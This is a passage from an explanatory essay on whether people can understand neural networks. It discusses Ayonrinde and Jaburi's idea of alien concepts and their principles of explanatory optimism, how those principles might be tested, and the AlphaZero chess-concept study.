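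Claiming less may lead people to give up something valuable. Suppose a network misses 2% of cancers and doctors miss 5%. A hospital that refuses to use the network because nobody can explain it would miss 30 more cancers in every 1,000. The hospital might reasonably use the network because of its record in careful trials, while telling doctors and patients that there is no reliable explanation. However, a good record is weaker evidence about unusual patients. A claim can also be too weak to help, like the proof that an email filter blocks only exact copies of a password.

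### Could people learn to understand everything that matters?

The more of a network people can learn to understand, the less often they will have to fall back on acceptance or weaker claims. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if it plays a part in a network's computations but people cannot understand it, even with effort, translation or good explanations. Unfamiliar concepts, such as AlphaZero's concepts about bishops, are not alien if people can learn them.

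Ayonrinde and Jaburi's strong principle of explanatory optimism holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak principle replaces "everything" with "most". Under both principles, people may take as long as they need and use concise explanations, memory devices and other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principles as conjectures and do not argue for them. They think that mechanistic interpretability depends on at least the weak principle, and that researchers should consider changing direction if someone refutes it.

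They compare the idea to computational universality, the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. But simulating a network is not enough to understand it, because people can have a complete record of its calculations and still not know why it gave its answer.

A single alien concept that was important to a network's behaviour would refute the strong principle. But it would be hard to show that a concept is alien, because people who have failed to learn it might succeed with a better teacher. A defender could also say that the network belongs to a higher complexity class than the principle covers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave these classes for future work to define, and until someone does, no observation can clearly refute the principle.

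The weak principle is easier to test because it concerns amounts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring how much of the variation in a network's behaviour people can understand. Suppose that figure stayed at 40% despite years of better teaching, while other AI systems easily learned the remaining concepts from the same examples. That would show that the examples contained enough information, so the obstacle would probably be the human learners. If the figure instead fell steadily as networks became more capable, that would be further evidence against the principle.

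The chess study gives optimists some support, since all four grandmasters improved, but they still missed more than half of the puzzles afterwards. Schut and colleagues had also discarded any concept that another AI agent couldn't learn, so their results don't show how much of AlphaZero's play people could understand.

Even if the strong principle is true, understanding may come too late to be useful. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas in the Riemann hypothesis proof to take years. If a network took as long to understand, its developers might have replaced it several times by then.
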